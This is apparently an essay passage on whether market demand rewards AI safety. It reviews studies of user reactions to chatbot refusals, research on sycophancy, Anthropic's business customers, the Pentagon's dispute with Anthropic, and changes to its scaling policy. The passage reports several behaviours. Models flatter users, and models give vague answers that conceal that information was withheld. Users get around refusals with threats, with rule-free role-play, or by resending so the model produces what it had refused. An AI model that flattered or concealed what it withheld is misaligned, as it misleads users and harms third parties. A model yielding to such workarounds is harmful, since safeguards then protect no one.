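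Finally, buying a safeguard may be nobody's job. In the 2010 "flash crash", interactions between different firms' trading programs helped to briefly wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. No single firm could have prevented this by making its own program safer, and it would have been hard to decide which one to blame. Responsibility can also be unclear inside a company. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, observe that security teams know how to deal with attacks but have historically lacked the skills to judge whether a model's ordinary behaviour is harmful. A company's security team will probably take on prompt injection, because it looks like a familiar security problem, but subtly biased advice from a model may fall outside every team's budget.

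Model organisms don't fit neatly under any of these causes. They are mature enough to study and don't make products less useful, but they can produce knowledge that a company would rather not have. Records of how people use AI create a similar problem. Strauss and colleagues note that detailed records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and that a company may be sued over what they show. They propose giving outside researchers access to these records and shielding companies that share them from some legal liability. They base the proposal on American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits when they do so in good faith.

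## Experiments and usage logs: how users respond to safeguards

Outside researchers rarely see AI companies' usage records, but they do have access to two large collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration website where visitors could try many models in 2023, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev (2026) used both in *RAW* (short for "refusal aversion in the wild") to estimate how often a refusal makes a user leave the conversation.

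A provider could measure how users respond to refusals by refusing some users at random and answering others, but it would then have to answer risky requests that it normally refuses. A business that uses the model through an API usually can't run this experiment because it can't change how often the model itself refuses. Kireyev's method doesn't require an experiment because it needs only existing logs.

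### The same request, refused and answered

Simply comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading. Refusals are concentrated on risky requests, and people who make those requests are less likely to continue whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, a small open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points.

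The method relies on randomness in how a model picks its words, which can make it refuse a request one time and answer it another. For example, one WildChat user asked GPT-4-Turbo twice in one month whether a much more powerful AI would create a game modelling everything about the Second World War, demanding a simple yes or no. The two requests differed only by a single space or similar character. The user left after the model refused one of them, but sent another message after it answered the other. The refusal probably explains the difference, but the user may just have been busy that day, so the study needs many such comparisons.

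For most requests, which have no exact match, Kireyev used statistical models to predict how likely the user would have been to continue after an answer, based on the request's content and a risk score. For example, GPT-4-Turbo refused to write a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The predicted chance that the user would have continued after an answer was 29%. The user left, so the refusal counts as a loss of 29 points. If the user had stayed, it would have counted as a gain of 71. The estimate for each language model is the average of these gains and losses, adjusted for errors in the predictions.

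This comparison works only if, among requests with similar content and risk, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. That may not hold, because some users include phrases meant to trick the model into answering. If the content measure misses those phrases, the comparison may match persistent users with casual ones. Kireyev can't rule this out, but calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the results. For six of the 13 most precise estimates, including four of the seven that show a clear loss, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. The other three clear losses are less robust.

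### How many users leave

The study covers 15 models. Some appear in more than one set of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and conversation set, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal clearly reduced the chance that the user continued. The last two columns below follow from Kireyev's figures and apply to the kinds of request that each model refused.

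| Model and conversations | Loss in points (95% range) | Continue after an answer | Continue after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 version | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) | 28% | 14% |
| Vicuna-33b | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 version | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) | 18% | 10% |
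| Vicuna-13b | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, sample chosen for risky requests | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) | 10% | 7% |

In these seven cases, a refusal cut the chance that a user would continue by about a quarter to a half. The other six showed no distinguishable effect, which doesn't always mean that there was none. For GPT-4o-mini, the range in one set of conversations was from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8. The estimate for GPT-4.1-mini, a loss of 0.2 points, is much more precise, but Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of its users would have continued even after an answer, so a refusal could not have lowered that share by much.

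The models are also old: the newest, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025, and the conversations end that July. The losses for the three versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo get smaller over time, perhaps because OpenAI's refusals became less annoying, but the ranges overlap so much that the trend could be due to chance. The method is also least informative for the most cautious models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few similar requests that it had answered for comparison.

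Refusals can end few conversations in total even if each one makes the user much more likely to leave. In the 14,848 conversations of general traffic, GPT-4o refused 540 risky requests. Each refusal raised the chance that the conversation ended by 7.6 percentage points, so together they ended about 41 conversations that would otherwise have continued, or one in 360 of all conversations. This estimate leaves out refusals of requests that did not score as risky. A role-play app would probably lose more conversations, because its users make more risky requests.

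The two results for GPT-4o come from the same version of the model, so the effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. Kireyev therefore recommends that businesses run the analysis on their own logs, which costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. The results could help a business find refusals that annoy customers without protecting anyone, but Kireyev warns against using them to argue for dropping refusals that do protect people.

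### Why continuing a chat is not staying a customer

Many users who continue after a refusal try to get around it. Of their next messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, 20% used tactics such as threats or asking the model to play a character without rules, and 10% moved on to a new topic. Users who continue aren't necessarily satisfied, so the figures may understate how much people dislike refusals.

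In an extreme case, GPT-3.5-turbo users seemed 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the range runs from 6 points less likely to 22 points more likely. About 41% of their messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused to write. Those refusals lost the provider little business and did little to prevent harm.

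Kireyev's study is good evidence that refusals end some conversations, but it can't show how many paying customers they drive away. It measured only whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply, and someone who gave up on one request may have come back later with another. Both websites were free, so nobody had a subscription to cancel, and they attracted many enthusiasts who wanted to test the models.

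### What people choose when they see both answers

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to today's gold price, won 16%. When an ethical refusal competed with an ordinary answer, it won 4% of the time.

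These votes are weaker evidence of cause than Kireyev's comparisons because Pasch did not compare the same model refusing and answering the same prompt. The gap between 8% and 36% partly reflects which models refuse and which prompts they refuse. A cautious model might also lose votes because it generally writes worse. After adjusting for the models, the length of each response and its similarity to the prompt, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 points.

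Voters also see the other model's answer, whereas most customers see only the refusal. This may help explain why refusals do so badly in the votes while many of Kireyev's users carried on. The votes are a better guide to what happens when a customer can switch between two open chatbots.

Many of the refusals may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. When the tool did flag the prompt, voters preferred the refusal 11% of the time instead of 7%, and 15% when the prompt concerned illegal activity. But those refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won. Providers can please customers by refusing fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, but some customers will dislike the necessary refusals too.

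These customers may go to a provider with weaker safeguards. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same website, now called LMArena, to build an economic model of how people choose between AI models. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let lower-quality open-source models compete for the risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, proprietary models could gain even more market share. So a common rule would protect careful providers from losing business to lax ones, but it might also leave customers with fewer providers.

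### How the wording of a refusal matters

A provider can also try to make the same refusal less annoying. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate 3,840 responses on scales from 1 to 7. Each question came with a harmless or malicious motive for the participant to imagine. For instance, someone asking for experiments with household chemicals might be a science teacher or planning something dangerous.

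| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance (a vague answer) | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

Partial compliance drew the mildest reaction of the four ways of withholding an answer. The model discusses the subject in general terms but leaves out anything the user could act on, without disclosing that it is doing so. For example, it might answer a question about a chemical process by explaining that the outcome depends on temperature and other conditions.

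Participants nevertheless rated these vague answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. This suggests that customers may prefer a safeguard partly because they don't notice it. A real science teacher could mistake the vague answer for the best one available and not look elsewhere. Listing what was left out could prevent this, but the experiment did not test such answers, so we don't know how favorably participants would rate them.

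The participants' imagined motives made little difference to their ratings, and they preferred a full answer even when playing someone malicious. They may not have played the part very seriously. If the result holds for real users, though, a provider can't use satisfaction ratings to determine which requests it should refuse.

Users disliked partial compliance less than any other kind of refusal, but Zheng and colleagues tested nine AI models and found that the models used it less often than other kinds. The reward models used in preference training often gave it the lowest score. Training a model on what people supposedly prefer can therefore still produce refusals that they dislike.

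Other evidence suggests that users respond better to safeguards when they still get something useful. In Pasch's data, answers that began with an ethical warning won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won 4%. Kireyev found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo lost 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

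Explaining refusals seems to make users more satisfied with them only if refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI system's responses to 18 questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, in which the system said it was unable to answer, and the rest were a mix of correct and false answers. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. When there were two refusals, adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

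Even 1.91 is a poor score, since 1 means "not at all satisfied". These refusals were also due to missing knowledge rather than safety concerns, and people may react differently to a refusal that implies they have bad intentions.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Seeing a system sometimes refuse did not make them trust its other answers more. A company that trains its model to decline questions it can't answer accurately may therefore get little credit for it. However, participants' overall ratings of the system did not differ clearly between the groups, which suggests that people can dislike a refusal without thinking much less of the product.

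### When users prefer the less safe behaviour

Safety researchers want to remove sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or praise users more than they deserve, but users often prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases.

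The same researchers ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute and a response from an AI that either supported the person or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a less flattering AI over eight rounds. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But those who had discussed their own conflicts with it felt 25% more in the right than those who had used the other AI, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This would also harm the friend or relative waiting for the apology, who isn't the AI company's customer.

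People still choose flattery when they can compare it with something else. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% picked the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half preferred one of the other two, so there is also some demand for an AI that doesn't flatter.

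The preference extends beyond personal advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested how people respond to flattery in everyday tasks. Participants felt less respected by an AI designed to be objective than by an ordinary one or either of two flattering versions. A provider that made its model more objective might therefore get complaints even if the answers improved.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the new version within days because it praised users too heavily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

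The trials and the backlash may be consistent with each other. People may enjoy a compliment in one answer but stop believing compliments when the model praises everything, including obviously bad ideas. So customer demand may limit flattery that people notice, but it will do less to limit the subtler kind that made participants feel they were in the right in their own conflicts.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, but the protesters were probably a small minority. Many of them missed the model's warmth or writing style, which isn't the same as wanting flattery.

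Consumers got much less when they wanted better privacy. This may be because a model's personality affects every conversation, so users notice at once when it changes, while most never find out whether anyone has read their chats. If so, consumer pressure will mostly affect how models behave towards users, and it can make them more flattering as easily as it can make them safer.

### Why businesses may want something different

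These studies mostly measured the reactions of people who were using the AI. In a business, the person paying for the AI often isn't the person it flatters. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month, and 300 of them fall outside the shop's policy. If the agent tends to agree with customers and approves half of those 300, at $40 each, it costs the shop $6,000 a month. The customers may rate the agent highly, but the shop will want a less agreeable one.

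A software company has a similar reason to want an AI that criticises its programmers' code, since an error the AI doesn't point out may take hours to find later. Refusals can also be more valuable to a business than to the person who receives them. Nahar and colleagues suggest that systems for medicine, law and security may need to refuse when the evidence is weak, even if users would rather have an answer. A hospital, for example, has good reason to accept that refusals will annoy some doctors, because it has to deal with the consequences of a wrong dose.

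But businesses may also judge AI products by how much their employees or customers like them, in which case they would still favor models that flatter. Some also profit directly from flattery. A companion app earns more when people keep talking to it, so the company that runs it may want an agreeable model even more than its users do.

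## Surveys and purchases: what buyers say and what they do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that an AI company's customers affect how safe its products are. He says companies that sell to consumers tend to turn to advertising, which rewards them for making their products addictive. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, whose interests he thinks fit better with safety. If he is right, some costly safety practices could spread because businesses prefer suppliers that follow them.

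### The case that safety sells

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting products ahead of safety, and Dario Amodei says they had no idea how they would make money. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Anthropic expected to be earning revenue at a rate of nearly $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, more than ten times what it had made in 2024. It had over 300,000 business customers, and the number on course to spend more than $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year.

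Some buyers gave safety as their reason. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that the company's customers had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic. These customers, especially in finance and health care, thought Claude was more secure than its competitors, and Kahn notes that independent safety tests support this view. Johnston's account is second-hand, but it is better evidence than a provider's own claims because the customers acted on their opinion.

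A safeguard bought for one purpose can also serve another. A hospital may pay for a model that is hard to trick only to protect its records. But the public gets some protection too, because it is also harder to get instructions for making a weapon from such a model. If much of safety research works this way, customers can help pay for the public's safety even if they only want to protect themselves.

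### Coding, cloud and price

Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, particularly coding, and he gives safety less credit. The companies in his article had various reasons for choosing it.

| Company | Why it used Claude |
|---|---|
| Salesforce | Its customers thought Claude was more secure |
| Figma | Claude wrote better code for a tool that builds working prototypes |
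| IBM | Claude could work with IBM's own code, including in old languages such as COBOL |
| Microsoft | Claude was better at spreadsheets and presentations |
| Novo Nordisk | A system built around Claude cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes |

Only one of the five reasons is about security. These examples show that a company could have good reasons to buy Claude without thinking about safety, but a journalist chose them, so we can't tell from them how common each reason is.

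Cloud availability probably helped too. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and built Claude into its cloud service, the largest in the world. A company that already kept its data there could start using Claude with little extra work.

Claude succeeded even though its rivals were considerably cheaper, and Kahn thinks customers paid extra for its accuracy. He reports that most businesses would pay more for even a slight improvement on important tasks, but that this could change as the models become more alike.

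Anthropic's executives say that safety and reliability can't really be separated. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. The executives' argument is fair for made-up facts and ignored instructions, which hurt the customer directly, but making a model better at coding doesn't stop it from helping with a biological weapon.

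To tell whether customers chose Claude for its safety or its coding ability, one would look for a period when a rival matched it at coding but had weaker safeguards. Google's and OpenAI's newest models beat some Claude models on coding tests in late 2025, but Anthropic retook the lead on most rankings before the end of November. Few large companies could have tested a new supplier and switched in that time. The case that customers chose Claude for safety would be much stronger if they had stayed with it through a year of worse coding and higher prices.

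In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made things "even harder" for itself with its safety work. This is consistent with what he told Kahn, since some safety work can attract customers while the rest costs money. But his remark is some evidence that safety work can be a commercial burden, because he has an incentive to tell customers and investors that safety is good for business.

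### What buyers mean by trust

Kahn also cites a Menlo Ventures survey, which found that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures, noting that it had more than a million business customers. Menlo's market shares and OpenAI's customer count could both be right if Anthropic's customers spend more. Anthropic and OpenAI told investors in 2025 that Anthropic was earning slightly more from its API, $3.1 billion against OpenAI's $2.9 billion. None of these figures shows why customers bought what they did.

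The independent survey by Pan and colleagues comes closer. It found that far more developers of AI agents put technical performance first than put compliance or governance first. But the question was about the agents they were building, not about what they required from a supplier.

Surveys that ask buyers about "trust" or "security" can mislead because the words cover different worries. The programmers who told Stack Overflow that they distrust AI tools meant that the tools give wrong answers. A bank that asks whether an AI service is secure usually wants to know who can see its data. A safety researcher who calls a model secure may mean that it won't help a terrorist. If 90% of buyers said in a survey that security was essential, they could all be referring only to the security of their own files.

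Providers seem to know which meaning of safety sells. Anthropic tells businesses in an information sheet that its safety measures mean "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". All three benefits go to the buyer, though bad publicity and fines often result from harm to someone else, such as a customer insulted by a chatbot or a patient whose records leaked.

A survey could measure concern for outsiders more directly by having buyers choose between two equally capable models, one of which costs 3% more and refuses to help with biological weapons. A buyer whose staff would never ask for such help gains almost nothing from the refusals, so the share willing to pay the extra 3% would show how much buyers value outsiders' safety. Their answers would still be hypothetical, so companies' actual choices are also worth examining.

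### What companies choose when a model is free

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

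IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The article also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

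If an American model cost Airbnb one cent more for each of those 330,000 daily tasks, the company would pay an extra $1.2 million a year. It would get little for the money if the main difference were better protection against misuse, because a guest asking about a late checkout doesn't care whether the same model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack.

That protection matters a great deal to other people. The committees' report says that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But attackers could download such a model whether or not Airbnb used a Chinese one, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything. Their choices are therefore only weak evidence that the two companies made the world more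 dangerous, but they more strongly suggest that a provider can spend heavily on protecting the public and gain no advantage with a customer like Airbnb.

Airbnb protected itself by running the models on servers in the United States. The committees agreed that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Downloading a model is also a very strong data control because no provider receives the conversations. The customers who resisted Anthropic's retention rule wanted something similar. A company that cares a lot about privacy may therefore choose a model that no outside provider can monitor for misuse.

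Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, draws a harsher conclusion in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), saying that companies and utilities will always ignore security and safety to save money upfront. "Always" is too strong, since banks spent months negotiating over who could hold their data. The committees collected documents from only three companies, all of which used Chinese models, so their report can't show how many others considered and rejected them.

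The third company, Anysphere, shows how hard it can be for buyers to choose on safety grounds. Anysphere makes the coding tool Cursor, which relied heavily on Claude in 2025. When it angered users by raising prices that June, it partly blamed Anthropic. It later built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. Cost may have been one reason, though adapting a model itself also gives a company more control. The public learned of the base model's origin only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models, for safety or other reasons, could have been using one without knowing.

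### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The US Defense Department knew what Anthropic's safeguards were and objected to them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

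Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth argued Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly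 during an important military operation. The surviving designation limits the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear this one.

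Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about reliability, which Anthropic's sales staff say is inseparable from safety. Anthropic considers a model unreliable if it might make a lethal mistake in a weapon, while the Pentagon considers it unreliable if it might refuse an order. So a customer can want a reliable model and still want fewer safeguards, especially when the safeguards protect other people.

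The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was due to run for two years and was worth about $100 million a year, or 1% of the annual revenue rate the company expected by the end of 2025. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If that is right, most of the loss came from outside the contract. An ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can withdraw only its own spending, but the government may also have driven away contractors and other customers who didn't want trouble with it.

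Anthropic kept its two limits despite these losses. This is strong evidence that its leaders believe in them, though they may also have expected that giving in would upset employees or other customers.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

A month before the designation, Anthropic had dropped a broader promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. The policy describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Under the original version, published in September 2023, Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

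Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It couldn't reliably tell when a model had become dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials that might settle the matter took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models will need. The research organisation RAND says its highest standard for protecting a model from theft can't currently be met and will probably require help from the national security community.

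Anthropic expected that if it paused while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, leaving less careful companies in front. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

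Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests and showing that it was open for business. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting this openly was better than quietly breaking them later.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about Anthropic's revised policy but became more positive. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. The new version keeps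 the existing protections and adds a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better at a similar cost, though it still largely judges its own progress.

Anthropic does not mention business customers in its explanation. If they had been willing to pay for the promise to pause, the company would have had a commercial reason to keep it. Instead, it expected to lose its position if it paused. It did keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it could introduce at a reasonable cost. One would expect this if customers tolerate low-cost safeguards but won't wait for a supplier that stops releasing models.

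Yet the policy had spread to other companies with no sign that customers wanted it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 a total of 11 other companies had done so. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring large AI developers to publish such frameworks. Concern for reputation and the expectation of new laws probably explain more of the spread than sales do. Publishing a framework also costs much less than holding back a finished product.

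In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop better protection against unauthorised hacking. That April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

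*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If the new model would have brought in, hypothetically, an extra $500 million a month, a six-week delay would cost about $700 million. Investors may have thought that avoiding a serious incident was worth more than the lost sales. But they may also have taken the delay as a sign that the model was unusually powerful, or been reacting to something else. A rise in the share price is also weak evidence of what customers want, since they neither gain nor lose from it.

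Dario Amodei doesn't seem to be relying on customers or investors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily.

### Making harm to others the buyer's problem

If customers won't pay to protect strangers, someone with power over those customers can give them a reason to. A large buyer can do this through procurement rules, the conditions that suppliers must meet to win its business. For example, the House committee chairs want the US government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Under that rule, a contractor that saves $1 million a year with such a model would have to weigh that saving against its profit from government contracts, whether or not it agreed that the model was dangerous.

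A buyer can't enforce such a rule without knowing which models its suppliers use, so the chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot's model from the start. The list would also help buyers enforce rules that have nothing to do with China, such as requiring every model in a product to have passed certain safety tests.

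The chairs' main historical example suggests that warnings alone do little. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An early purchasing rule is much cheaper if buyers can still switch easily. DoorDash said it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but might need six months to replace one that was built into a larger system.

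Insurance works differently, because an insurer cares about harm to strangers only if its customer might have to pay for it. In the earlier example of a company whose AI agent is breaking into a stranger's computers, finding the problem would cost the company $10,000 and save it only $5,000 in damage, while the stranger stands to lose $1 million.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the stranger will trace the attack and win a lawsuit for the full amount. The expected cost to the company's insurer is $200,000. The insurer can offer a discount of, say, $20,000 to companies that check their alerts and still be far better off. With the discount, checking saves the company $25,000 and costs it $10,000, so it now pays to check.

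If the chance of a successful lawsuit is only 0.1%, the insurer expects to pay $1,000 and can't afford a larger discount. Checking the alerts would then save the company at most $6,000, so it would keep ignoring them. Insurance passes legal responsibility on to the people who can prevent the harm, but only where someone is likely to sue. It also works poorly for catastrophes, because an insurer normally limits how much it will pay. With a limit of $10 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one.

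A procurement rule avoids these limits because a buyer can require a safeguard even against harm that no court would trace. But the buyer can just as easily require a supplier to remove one, as the Pentagon tried to do. An insurer has less reason to demand that a supplier remove a safeguard that prevents claims.

How well either kind of condition works depends on how it is checked. Insurers that cover cyberattacks commonly ask whether a company's staff need a second login step, such as a code from a phone. For AI, they might ask whether the company keeps audit logs of its agents' actions. A company could truthfully answer yes without ever reading the logs. An insurer that wanted alerts investigated would have to ask for records of how staff handled them, or stage a harmless attack and see whether anyone responded.
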